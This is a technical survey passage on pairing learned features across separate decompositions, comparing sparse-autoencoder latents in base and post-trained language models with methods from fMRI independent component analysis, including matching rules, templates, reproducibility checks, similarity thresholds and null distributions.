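With 131,072 latents on each side, the similarity table has about 17 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take 69 GB, close to the full memory of a large graphics processor. Best match doesn't require storing the whole table at once, because the program can compute it in blocks and keep only the largest value in each column. For mutual nearest neighbours, the program also keeps the largest value in each row, which takes almost no extra memory or computation.

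Hungarian assignment needs many entries of the similarity matrix at once, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Doubling both dictionaries multiplies the time by up to eight. For 131,072 latents, the cube is about $2 \times 10^{15}$, although solvers usually finish well before this limit. Gerasimov and colleagues chose best match partly to avoid this computation. A common compromise is to keep only the few most similar candidates for each latent and solve the assignment among those.

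### A test with known pairs

Nobody knows the true partners of a language model's latents, so it is hard to say which rule makes fewer mistakes. Brain recordings offer a test with known answers. In *CHORUS*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) used EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from ten people who looked at the same 200 test images. They set one person aside and predicted the average response of the other nine to each image. Their program then had to pair that person's 200 responses with the 200 predictions without information about which image had produced which response.

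With one decoder, Hungarian assignment paired all 200 responses and got 73.45% of the pairs right, or about 147. Mutual nearest neighbours kept about 134 pairs and got 78.07% of those right, or about 105. The stricter rule was somewhat more accurate, but it left about a third of the responses unpaired, although every response had a correct partner. In a comparison of dictionaries, features left unpaired in this way would be false orphans, which have a counterpart but are counted as having none.

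Part of the accuracy advantage of mutual nearest neighbours, the stricter rule, came from which responses it kept. When Zuo and colleagues compared the two methods on only those responses in one training run, Hungarian assignment paired 82.65% correctly, against 79.17% for mutual nearest neighbours. Considering all the pairs together helped because a wrong candidate was often already matched to its correct response. Mutual nearest neighbours also needed a correction for candidates that lie close to almost everything, since each of these can keep only one partner and the other responses get none. Hungarian assignment doesn't need the correction because it changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount.

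The test favours Hungarian assignment because each response had exactly one true partner. Zuo and colleagues also tried the rules with only 100 of the 200 responses, so that half of the candidates had no true partner, and measured how often the complete system identified the right image. With all 200 responses, Hungarian assignment led mutual nearest neighbours by 78.37% to 69.23% on one decoder and by 73.40% to 66.92% on the other. With 100 responses, Hungarian assignment scored 61.07% and mutual nearest neighbours 61.22% on the first decoder, and 59.47% and 57.92% on the second. Comparing a base model with its assistant is harder still, because latents on both sides may lack a partner.

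## How brain imaging matches independent components across people

Neuroscientists face the same pairing problem when they compare brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in a series of three-dimensional images made up of small cubes called voxels. Wein and colleagues analyzed scans of people at rest. Each scan lasted 14.4 minutes and produced 1,200 images with voxels 2 mm wide.

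For person $i$, let each row of $X_i$ be one image and each column one voxel. ICA writes this matrix as

$$X_i = A_i S_i .$$

Each row of $S_i$ is a map that gives every voxel's weight in one component. The matching column of $A_i$ is the component's time course, its strength in each image. fMRI researchers usually look for independent maps rather than independent time courses, because the data contain many more voxels than images (Majeed and Avison, 2014, *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI*). Some components come from breathing, heartbeat or the scanner. Others are brain networks, groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together.

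Before the analysis, software warps each brain scan to a standard shape, so that a given voxel covers roughly the same place in everyone. This gives maps from different people shared coordinates, much as a base model and its post-trained version share coordinates for their activations. But the components still come out in an arbitrary order for each person.

ICA may also find different components in different people. Mirzaeian, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrafine brain intrinsic connectivity networks template via very-high-order independent component analysis*, attribute this to differences between people, differences in how the scans were made, and changes in brain activity over time. The components also depend on how many the researcher chooses to extract. Majeed and Avison note that too few give vague maps that cover much of the brain, while too many fit noise and give maps with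 only scattered voxels. *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression* used 30 components as a compromise between separating too little and splitting the major networks. A network that is close to splitting could easily form one component in one person and two in another, like the split refusal latent in the earlier example.

### Separate ICA, then matching

The most direct solution is to run ICA on each person separately and then match the maps, usually by spatial correlation, which is the correlation between two maps across all voxels. This equals the cosine between the maps after subtracting each map's mean, so it is similar to the decoder cosine for SAE latents.

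Ten people with 20 components each give 200 maps and 18,000 pairs of maps from different people. Esposito, Scarabino and colleagues (2005), in *Independent component analysis of fMRI group studies by self-organizing clustering*, proposed grouping the maps into clusters instead of matching them between two people at a time. van de Ven, Bledowski and colleagues, in *Visual Target Modulation of Functional Connectivity Networks Revealed by Self-Organizing Group ICA*, applied the method to a visual task and described it as hierarchical clustering of spatially similar components. This kind of clustering starts with each map in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. A cluster that contains a map from nearly everyone represents a shared network.

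A network found only in patients would form a cluster of patients' maps. Esposito and colleagues recommend the method for finding such subgroup patterns because it can identify what people have in common while preserving much of the variation between them. A single unmatched map is weak evidence, since ICA may have failed to separate a common network in that person. If similar maps appear in 40 of 50 patients and in none of the healthy people, such failures are an unlikely explanation.

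A tight cluster isn't necessarily a brain network, though. According to the manual for BrainVoyager, an fMRI analysis program, structured noise may also form very tight clusters, because shared preprocessing often makes it look very similar across people. Similarly, some latents in Marks and colleagues' artificial data matched well across two SAEs but resembled no true feature.

Wein and colleagues used Hungarian assignment for a similar task. They had 20 maps for each of ten people, but these were not finished ICA components. They had reduced each person's recording to 20 images, separated every image into patterns of finer and coarser detail, and kept the coarsest. Their program takes the first person's maps as the reference $R$. For each later person $s$, it pairs the maps with the reference by correlation, puts them in the matching order as $\tilde V_s$, and updates the average:

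$$R \leftarrow \frac{s-1}{s}\,R + \frac{1}{s}\,\tilde V_s .$$

After ten people, each person has contributed one tenth of every reference map. The pairing may depend on the order in which people are added, because each new person is compared with the average so far. Hungarian assignment also forces every map into some average, including a map that only one person has. Wein and colleagues advise making separate references for patients and healthy people, since neurological disease could fundamentally change resting activity. A researcher who does this then has to match the two sets of references to each other.

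### Group ICA

Group ICA avoids matching by decomposing everyone's data at once. Calhoun (2025), in *Data-guided neuroimaging and visualization*, recalls that it was devised to get components that correspond across people.

The method first reduces each person's data by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of images that account for most of the variance. It then stacks the reduced datasets so that each column holds the same voxel for every person, and applies PCA again to the whole stack. A single ICA then decomposes the reduced stack. *Risperidone Effects on Brain Dynamic Connectivity*, for instance, kept 120 principal components per person, reduced the stack to 100, and extracted 100 independent components. With 50 people, the stack would have 6,000 rows before the second reduction.

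Leaving out the reduction for each person, the model for $N$ people is

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_1 \\ \vdots \\ X_N \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_N \end{bmatrix} S .$$

There is only one set of maps, $S$, so component 7 is the same network in everyone. The individual time courses come from reversing the reduction. Let $X$ be the stack and let the columns of $U$ be its leading left singular vectors, the directions that PCA keeps. ICA splits the reduced data into $U^\top X = MS$. Multiplying by $U$ gives $X \approx UMS$, and the rows that belong to person $i$ give

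$$A_i = U_i M .$$

This step is called back-reconstruction. It can also produce individual maps. One simple way is to ask which maps best explain a person's own images, given that person's time courses. The least-squares answer is

$$\hat S_i = (A_i^\top A_i)^{-1} A_i^\top X_i .$$

Other versions run a new ICA on each person, guided by the group maps. *Dynamic connectivity and the effects of maturation in youth* uses this approach because it captures individual variation well.

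Esposito and colleagues point out that stacking the data requires assumptions that separate ICA doesn't. Li, Eloyan and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Group ICA-Based Connectivity Measures from fMRI*, state the main one, that everyone has the same maps and only the time courses differ. They pooled data from 13 people whose memory or other mental abilities had declined and 13 matched controls, then looked for group differences in the time courses. Under this model, a network that exists only in patients can still receive a map, but its weights in the healthy people's $A_i$ should be near zero.

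If the second PCA keeps only the strongest directions, it may discard such a network before ICA starts. Suppose that 10 of 100 people are patients, that everyone's data have the same total variance, and that the new network accounts for 2% of the variance in each patient and none in anyone else. It then accounts for only 0.2% of the pooled variance and ranks below a network that accounts for 0.5% in everyone. Majeed and Avison warn that any weak signal can be lost this way when the researcher keeps too few components.

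Pooling can also blur a network that sits in slightly different places in the two groups. The shared map may then cover both positions and describe neither group well. Back-reconstruction restores some of the difference, but according to *A novel framework to quantify dynamic convergence and divergence*, group ICA still does not fully account for individual variability.

One remedy is to pool data only within each group. *Mapping Brain Response to Pain in Fibromyalgia Patients Using Temporal Analysis* ran a separate group ICA for each study group. A network specific to patients can then have its own component, but the two sets of components have no common order. The researcher has to match them, as with the dictionaries of a base model and its post-trained version.

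### Templates

A template fixes the order of the components in advance. *NeuroMark* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known pipeline of this kind, which has since produced several templates. *Path analysis* (Falakshahi, Rokham and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first was built. Its developers ran group ICA with 100 components on each of two large samples of healthy people, 823 from one project and 1,005 from another. They matched the two sets of components by spatial correlation, kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.4, and had five neuroscientists identify and label the brain networks among them. The template contains 53 networks. The other components either had no adequate match or did not qualify as brain networks, so 53 out of 100 is not the match rate.

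For a new person, the template constrains the ICA. Wein and colleagues use their averaged maps in the same way and write the constraint explicitly. If $y_m$ is the person's $m$-th map and $r_m$ the $m$-th reference, the program makes the maps as independent as possible subject to

$$\rho(y_m, r_m) \ge \varsigma ,$$

where $\rho$ measures similarity, for example by correlation. A high $\varsigma$ makes people's maps more alike, and a low one leaves more room for individual differences. The algorithm that Falakshahi and colleagues used treats independence and similarity to the template as two goals to pursue together. In both cases the $m$-th map corresponds to the $m$-th reference, so the results need no matching. Once the template exists, the method also works on a single scan.

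A template made from healthy people doesn't include networks found only in patients, so constrained ICA will not return them. At most, the extra activity might distort the map of a similar network. Falakshahi and colleagues used the template because they wanted to compare connections between the same networks in 160 healthy people and 151 people with schizophrenia. With a later, finer template, Mirzaeian and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia had weaker connections between the cerebellum and deep structures such as the thalamus, and stronger ones between the cerebellum and regions for movement and touch. Studies like these can reveal a lot about how known networks interact, but neither could have found a new network because both fixed the list beforehand.

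### Reruns and split halves

ICA can give different results on the same dataset because the algorithm starts from random numbers. A procedure called ICASSO measures this variation by repeating the ICA many times, pooling all the components and clustering them by similarity. When a component appears in every run, its copies form a tight, isolated cluster. ICASSO scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside it. For example, averages of 0.93 and 0.06 give a score of 0.87.

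The thought-suppression study ran ICA ten times, changing the random start and resampling the data each time. *Changes of Functional and Effective Connectivity in Smoking Replenishment* used 20 random starts and kept the most central component from each cluster. Such reruns can reveal an unreliable solution, but they all use scans of the same people. Testing whether a component recurs in other people requires a second sample or splitting the first one.

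Mirzaeian and colleagues did both checks when they made a 500-component NeuroMark template. They started with scans from 100,517 people, of which 57,709 passed quality control. They extracted 500 components from the pooled data and removed those with an ICASSO score below 0.80. They then randomly split the people into two halves, ran a new 500-component ICA on each half, and matched the components by spatial correlation, using the full-sample components as the reference. They repeated this 50 times and discarded every component whose average correlation between halves was below 0.80. They then kept the remaining components that lay mainly in grey matter and did not resemble known artefacts, such as head movement.

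The final template has 131 networks, 26% of the original 500. ICA can probably reproduce a larger share, because the last step also removes artefacts, which may recur perfectly. Among the 131, the visual networks were the most stable, with average correlations above 0.95.

A network could pass the split-half test even if only some people have it. The original samples contained people with various diagnoses, and a random split gives each half about the same share of them. A network found only in patients could therefore recur in both halves, if the pooled ICA extracted it at all.

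### From people to a pair of models

Each of these solutions has a counterpart for a base model and its post-trained version.

| Solution | Brain imaging | Two language models | A feature that only one model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decomposition | One ICA per person, then matching | One SAE per model, then matching | Left unmatched, along with the mistakes of either SAE |
| Pooling | One ICA on everyone's data | One dictionary learned from both models | May get its own latent, merge with another or be missed |
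| Template | Known networks guide ICA in new people | The base model's SAE applied to the assistant | Gets no latent of its own |

Pooling can mean two things for language models. Suppose both models read the same $T$ tokens, and let $X_B$ and $X_C$ be their activations, with one row per token. Group ICA corresponds to placing one matrix under the other:

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_B \\ X_C \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} Z_B \\ Z_C \end{bmatrix} D^\top .$$

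The models share the directions in $D$, and each has its own record of when they are active. Placing the matrices side by side does the opposite:

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_B & X_C \end{bmatrix} \approx Z \begin{bmatrix} D_B^\top & D_C^\top \end{bmatrix} .$$

Now the models share the activations in $Z$ and each has its own directions, as in a crosscoder. A feature specific to one model is diluted less here than in the example with 100 people, because each model supplies half of the data. If both models have the same variance, a feature that accounts for 2% of the variance in one model accounts for about 1% of the total. A refusal feature could still be too rare in ordinary text for the dictionary to learn it.

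Borobia and colleagues in effect used a template when they applied a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies of the model. If a base model's dictionary is applied to an assistant in the same way, a direction missing from the dictionary might raise the reconstruction error, which is a useful warning but doesn't identify the new feature. A large dictionary may also express the new direction as a sum of several old ones, and then the error would hardly change.

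The comparison with patients and healthy people is limited because an assistant is made from its base model, whereas patients and controls are different people. The study of smokers is a closer match. Researchers scanned the same heavy smokers after they had gone without cigarettes and again after they had smoked, then stacked both sets of scans for a single group ICA. But that study included many people, so a change that appears in most of them is unlikely to be an accident of one scan. A base model and its assistant are only one pair. Retraining their SAEs from new random starts is like ICASSO, because it tests the decomposition without adding new subjects. To learn whether a kind of post-training usually adds a feature, one would need several assistants made from the same base model, such as the five reinforcement-learning runs whose weights Zhu and colleagues compared.

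Brain imaging also has far fewer components to match. Five experts can inspect every candidate for a template of 53 networks, but nobody can do this for the 131,000 latents of Paulo and Belrose's SAE. In addition, if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, basic ICA's solution is unique apart from order, sign and scale. There is less reason to expect repeated SAE training to give the same dictionary.

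Language models are much easier to compare in one respect, because two models can read exactly the same text and researchers can then compare their activity token by token. Two people resting in a scanner have different thoughts at different moments, so researchers cannot line up their time courses and have to rely on maps. Majeed and Avison describe an even simpler method for brain scans, which averages the recordings before ICA, and note that it suits activity with the same timing in every recording. Two models that read the same text meet this condition, but averaging would erase the differences between them that alignment researchers want to find.

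### ICA applied to language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA directly to language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. They treated the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers as fMRI signals, with tokens in place of time points and neurons in place of voxels. They pooled 100 text samples to obtain ten template networks, then ran ICA separately on other samples and looked for the same templates. They therefore matched networks across text samples in the same model, whereas brain imaging matches them across people.

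Liu and colleagues counted two networks as a match when they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons, counting each neuron once. Two networks of 30 neurons that share 10, for example, have an overlap of exactly $10/50 = 20\%$, so they don't match. Across four kinds of text (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code), the researchers found a total of 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are no longer enough. If so, a low match rate would reflect the ICA settings more than the model.

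They also switched off the networks' neurons to test whether the networks matter. A version of GPT-2 trained to classify news articles was 86% accurate. Switching off the ten networks, which contain less than 2% of the neurons, reduced this to 56%, whereas switching off a random 15% of neurons left it at 85%. The networks clearly contain important neurons, but ICA may pick out neurons with unusually strong activity, and a random selection doesn't control for that.

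Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, made ICA practical for individual layers of current models. They start from the idea that useful features tend to be selective, and selective features are far from Gaussian. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 0 for a Gaussian. A direction with value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. ICA explicitly looks for non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han found that SAE decoder directions are also less Gaussian than random ones, although SAEs aren't trained to make them so, and that ICA directions are less Gaussian still.

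Standard ICA software often failed to converge on the activations. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, it gave an acceptable solution in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han rescaled every activation to length 1 and accepted a solution once 95% of its components had converged, which raised the number of layers to 10. They drew 50 components at random from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). Annotators labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second expert wrote new prompts to test these labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. One component in GPT-2, for instance, responded to "bank" and stayed active through "deposit", "check" and "cash".

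The ICA components overlapped only partly with the features in public SAEs. Liu and Han compared each annotated component with its nearest SAE direction and found a median cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. At a threshold of 0.7, most ICA components would be orphans even though both methods had analyzed the same model. A comparison of a base model with its post-trained version has to use the same method for both, or the difference between methods will look like an effect of training. ICA also gives at most 2,304 components for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, far fewer than an SAE does. Liu and Han did not compare a base model with its post-trained version.

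Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the functional-network study, did make that comparison in *FNF*, but their purpose was to detect disguised copies of models. Their Functional Network Fingerprint runs ICA on each model separately and extracts 64 networks from ten passages of Wikipedia text. It averages the activity of each network's strongest neurons at every token to produce a time course, then correlates every time course from one model with every time course from the other on the same text. The final score is the highest of the $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ average correlations.

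Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored 0.949, and Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.958. Two models with Llama 2's architecture, trained from scratch on other data, scored only 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version. Shuffling the chat model's neurons left its score against the original at 0.999, because the method matches activity over time, regardless of how the neurons are numbered. At least one pattern of activity therefore survives post-training almost unchanged, and separately trained models do not share it.

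The score is a poor measure of how much post-training changed. It depends only on the single best pair, so the other 63 networks could all differ without lowering it. It also doesn't track the amount of further training. Liu and colleagues compared the Llama 2 chat model with other models derived from Llama 2. Vicuna, which had 370 million tokens of additional training, scored 0.60, while Llemma, which had 700 billion, scored 0.83. The score also depends on the text used. Ten Wikipedia passages would rarely activate features for refusing a request, so those features could change completely and leave the fingerprint intact.

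## How the matching threshold changes the count of new features

The threshold $\tau$ determines whether two latents count as the same feature, and it can cause two kinds of error. A false match is a pair that passes the threshold although the latents represent different features, which hides a feature that training added. A false orphan is a latent whose true match falls short of the threshold, so an old feature counts as new. Raising $\tau$ reduces false matches but produces more false orphans.

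Let $\pi$ be the share of the assistant's latents whose feature already exists in the base model. Let $F_{\text{old}}(\tau)$ be the fraction of those latents that score below $\tau$, and $F_{\text{new}}(\tau)$ the same fraction for latents that really are new. The share counted as new is then

$$\pi\,F_{\text{old}}(\tau) + (1-\pi)\,F_{\text{new}}(\tau).$$

The first term consists entirely of false orphans. If post-training adds few features, $\pi$ is close to 1 and this term can easily dominate. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 latents are new and that the threshold misclassifies 10% of each kind. The count then includes 450 new latents and 950 old ones. The total is 1,400, almost three times the true number, and 68% of the orphans are false.

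Which error is worse depends on the purpose. For someone searching an assistant for a dangerous feature added by training, missing the feature is worse than inspecting some false orphans. For someone claiming that training created 1,400 features, false orphans are worse because they inflate the count. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, studied brain components that recur across people. They considered inventing a shared component worse than adding one wrong member to a real group, and controlled the two error rates separately. Both errors are false matches, which are the natural concern when the aim is to find what people share. Model diffing aims to find the unmatched latents, so false orphans matter at least as much.

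### A worked example

For a fixed set of pairs, the count of new latents can only rise with $\tau$, because a similarity below 0.6 is also below 0.7. The same is true if the researcher solves the assignment again at each threshold, using dummy partners worth $\tau$. Suppose the best solution at $\tau$ accepts $k$ real pairs with total similarity $T$, and the best solution at a higher threshold $\tau'$ accepts $k'$ pairs with total $T'$. Each solution is at least as good as the other at its own threshold, so

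$$T - \tau k \ge T' - \tau k', \qquad T' - \tau' k' \ge T - \tau' k .$$

Adding the two gives $(\tau'-\tau)(k-k') \ge 0$, so $k'$ cannot exceed $k$.

How much the count of new features rises with the threshold depends on how the similarities are spread. For example, ten invented latents might have similarities to their partners of 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.12.

| Threshold | Accepted pairs | Counted as new |
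|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 80% |

Using different thresholds on the same ten similarities, one author could report that training left the features mostly intact and another that it replaced most of them. Even raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 increases the share of new features from 40% to 60%. But every threshold between 0.31 and 0.55 gives 20%, because none of the similarities fall in that range.

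### When the threshold hardly matters

A threshold is safe when the similarities form two peaks, one for correct pairs and one for wrong pairs, with a wide gap between them. In *Narrative comprehension beyond language*, Tikka, Kauttonen and Hlushchuk (2018) scanned 31 people while they watched a film scene and again while they read its screenplay. A single group ICA gave 40 components, each with one map for the film and one for the text, so the correct pairs were known. The correct pairs had an average correlation of 0.65 (SD 0.07), compared with 0.00 (SD 0.04) for the 1,560 wrong pairs.

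Any threshold from 0.16 to 0.37 is at least four standard deviations from both averages, so moving it within that range would change almost none of the matches. A threshold of 0.7 would reject about three quarters of the correct pairs, assuming their correlations are roughly normal. The correlations are probably this well separated because both maps of a component came from one decomposition, whereas two separately trained dictionaries would each add their own errors.

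A matching threshold can produce two peaks in how often SAE latents reappear across runs, even when the similarities themselves do not have two peaks. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each latent of one SAE, defined as a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. But these peaks are in the reappearance rate, which depends on the threshold. Two latents whose best cosines are always 0.72 and 0.68 hardly differ, yet the first counts as reappearing in every run and the second in none.

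When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tested. The types stayed in the same order of stability, and the older ReLU design was the most stable at every threshold they tested. Comparing two methods at the same threshold may therefore be more reliable than either method's count.

### What random directions would give

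One could try to set the threshold just above the cosine that chance produces. For a fixed unit vector and a random one in $d$ dimensions, all directions are equally likely, so we can take the fixed vector as the first axis. The cosine is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average squared cosine is $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.021 in 2,304 dimensions.

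Hyvärinen and Ramkumar use the exact law, in which the squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(d-1)/2$. For large $d$ the cosine itself is close to normal with variance $1/d$, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. A latent with $M$ candidate partners should then have at most about $M e^{-dt^2/2}$ of them above $t$. This number falls to 1 at

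$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}} .$$

With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the result is $\sqrt{19.4/2304} \approx 0.09$. The typical best match is slightly lower, near 0.08, because the formula uses an upper bound. Doubling the dictionary raises the result by only about 0.003, because $M$ appears inside a logarithm. Even the closest of all 268 million pairs between two such dictionaries would reach only about 0.13.

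Almost any pair worth discussing passes this test. The refusal latent's cosine of 0.62 would be about 30 standard deviations above zero in this space. But random directions are a weak comparison, because real dictionary directions cluster. For example, latents for contracts, courts and statutes might share a large component for legal text. A new legal latent added by training would then have a high cosine with several old ones.

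Hyvärinen and Ramkumar allow for some of this structure with an effective dimension, estimated from the similarities $\gamma$ between two people's components:

$$\tilde n = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]} .$$

For random directions, the effective dimension equals $d$. If the squared cosines between two dictionaries averaged 0.01 instead of 0.0004, the effective dimension would be 100 and the chance level for 16,384 candidates would rise from 0.09 to 0.44. Even 0.44 could be too low, because pairing picks the highest cosine for each latent, which usually comes from its own cluster, while the average covers all pairs.

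Hyvärinen and Ramkumar used the effective dimension to test scans of ten people with 48 components each. They grouped components that were significantly similar across people, after correcting for the number of comparisons. At a 5% error level, 149 of the 480 components (31%) joined a group, and at 1%, 132 did. Extracting 75 components per person instead of 48 had a larger effect, raising the share from 31% to 49%. In their simulations, the fitted distribution was less reliable with heavy-tailed noise, and false groups appeared in about 15% of trials when the limit was set at 10%.

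### Better null distributions

A null distribution contains the similarities a procedure gives when there is no real correspondence, and it is useful only if it keeps the data's other properties. *Brain pathology recapitulates physiology* (Vanasse, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 networks of brain activity with 19 networks of tissue changes found in disease, a total of 380 pairs. Brain maps are smooth, meaning that neighbouring voxels have similar values, and two smooth patterns overlap by accident far more than two patterns of independent voxels. The researchers therefore simulated noise images that were as smooth as the real maps. A correlation threshold of 0.31 kept the chance of even one false match among the 380 pairs below 1%. At that threshold, 14 disease networks and 13 activity networks had a match, or 68% of the total.

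They used the same threshold of 0.31 for decompositions into 45 and 70 networks, and the match rate stayed at about 64%. But 70 networks on each side give 4,900 pairs, so many more could match by chance. The maps may also differ in smoothness. A threshold calibrated on 380 pairs therefore no longer guarantees the 1% error rate, and the 64% may include more false matches than the 68%.

Wrong pairs from the real data, like the 1,560 in Tikka and colleagues' study, can serve as a null without any simulation. But the matching algorithm chooses each latent's partner from thousands of candidates, so a fair null also has to choose the best of thousands. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) omits this step and gives each latent another latent's stored match, without recomputing the matching. This can show that a latent's own match works better than another latent's,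 but not how good a match the search would have found by chance.

The same work also tests whether decoder cosine predicts when removing a latent from one SAE has the same effect as removing its partner from another. In every setting tested, a rule based on decoder cosine made more wrong predictions than a rule that also used the latents' activations. A researcher could use this kind of test to set a threshold directly, by choosing the similarity above which partners usually have the same effect, although the threshold would apply only to the kinds of effect tested.

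For co-activation, the null should break the link between two records of activity while leaving each record intact. A latent for legal text may fire many times within one document and then stay silent for the next hundred, and shuffling the tokens would destroy that pattern. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) explain that shuffled EEG recordings have less structure than real ones, so the chance level comes out too low and the result looks too significant. They use circular shifts instead, which slide one record along the other and move whatever runs off the end back to the beginning.

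The choice changed one of their conclusions. In a family of EEG models, larger models were more similar to a vision model. But similarity under circular shifts increased with model size at about the same rate, so the larger models had not become more similar to the vision model in content. Most of the increase came from greater sensitivity to slow changes over time.

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used circular shifts to test matches between SAE latents from three models that process video, audio and text. They selected 184 to 190 latents per model that predicted human brain responses, then paired them between models by Hungarian assignment over 13,383 shared time points. The average correlation of the pairs was 0.51 to 0.53, more than 13 times the largest value from any shift (p = 1/12,045).

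A strict version of this test solves the assignment again after every shift, so that the matches in the shifted data are also selected for high correlation. Choosing the best of fewer than 200 candidates raises a typical chance correlation roughly fourfold, so selection alone could not explain a factor of 13. But the null is easy to reject here because all the latents were chosen for their relation to the same brain responses. The test also concerns the average of all pairs, so it doesn't establish that any particular pair is correct.

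In *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*, Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011) object to cut-offs chosen "by eye", partly because components from repeated runs on one person are far more similar than components from different people. Their program builds a null distribution by pooling the components from all runs, dividing them at random into artificial runs, and repeating the complete matching on these. A component passes if components in the artificial runs rarely reach its level of reproducibility. The p-value cut-off can stay at 0.05 while the similarity it requires changes with the data.

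Pooling the latents of two dictionaries and randomly splitting them again would work poorly for a base model and its post-trained version. About half of the true pairs would still end up on opposite sides, so the null distribution would contain many real matches. Circularly shifting the activations in time avoids this problem, but the method can't be applied to decoder directions, which have no order in time.

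All these nulls estimate the scores of unrelated latents, so they protect against false matches between unrelated features. They don't measure how similar two estimates of one unchanged feature should be, which requires a replicate baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same model.

### Cut-offs in brain imaging and SAE research

Many published cut-offs are conventions. In *The Relationship Between Default Mode and Dorsal Attention Networks*, Satz, Halchenko and colleagues (2022) compared 30 components with seven published brain networks and kept the 21 that correlated at 0.2 or more. They inspected the rest by eye and kept one more, in the basal ganglia. In *Neural Networks Implicated in Autobiographical Memory Training*, Cȋrneci, Onu and colleagues (2022) required a correlation above 0.3 with a published template. After they also removed noise, 15 of the 50 components remained. NeuroMark's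 cut-off was 0.4.

SAE researchers often use a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues adopted it from earlier work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the highest signed decoder cosine, so a latent that points the opposite way does not match. Pendse and colleagues ignore the sign, which ICA leaves arbitrary.

| Comparison | Measure | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
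| Components and seven known networks (Satz and colleagues) | Spatial correlation | 0.2 | Convention |
| Components and a template (Cȋrneci and colleagues) | Spatial correlation | 0.3 | Convention |
| Activity and disease networks (Vanasse and colleagues) | Spatial correlation | 0.31 | Simulated noise maps |
| Two samples of healthy people (NeuroMark) | Spatial correlation | 0.4 | Convention |
| SAEs of one model (Paulo and Belrose) | Encoder and decoder cosine | 0.7 | Convention |

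The higher number does not make the SAE comparison stricter. Smoothing leaves few independent values in a map, so if chance correlations are roughly normal, Vanasse and colleagues' correlation of 0.31 is about four standard deviations above zero. A cosine of 0.7 between random directions in 2,304 dimensions would be 34 standard deviations above zero, but feature directions cluster, so that figure greatly overstates how unlikely a chance match is.

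The highest correlation that a real match can reach also varies. Noise and anatomical differences lower the correlation between two people's maps even when the network is the same. *NeuroMark*'s later 500-component template required 0.80, but it compared halves of a very large sample, where averaging removes most of the noise. Dividing networks into smaller components also lowers the similarity. When 30 components cover seven networks, each network is divided among about four components. If a component covers a quarter of a network and both maps are binary, their cosine is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, by the same arithmetic as for a split latent. A cut-off of 0.7 would reject the component even though it lies entirely inside the known network. Satz and colleagues wanted to label components, for which a low cut-off is reasonable.

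A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for calling two latents the same feature. It is an angle of about 46 degrees, so only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Matching at this threshold is not transitive, because two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and be perpendicular to each other.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a curve showing the share of latents counted as new at every threshold. The steeper the curve, the more the result depends on the choice of threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) partly does this by repeating its matching at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, once with decoder cosine and once with activation correlation. Each measure needs its own curve because the two can vary independently, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove. Such curves would also help with crosscoders, which need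 cut-offs on the lengths of decoder directions.

A curve for co-activation also needs an error band, since it depends on the text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents to get these bands for their soft-matching scores. In a synthetic test, their 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time, but coverage was much worse when a few rare documents had a large effect. Refusal latents could easily have this problem if only a handful of documents activate them.

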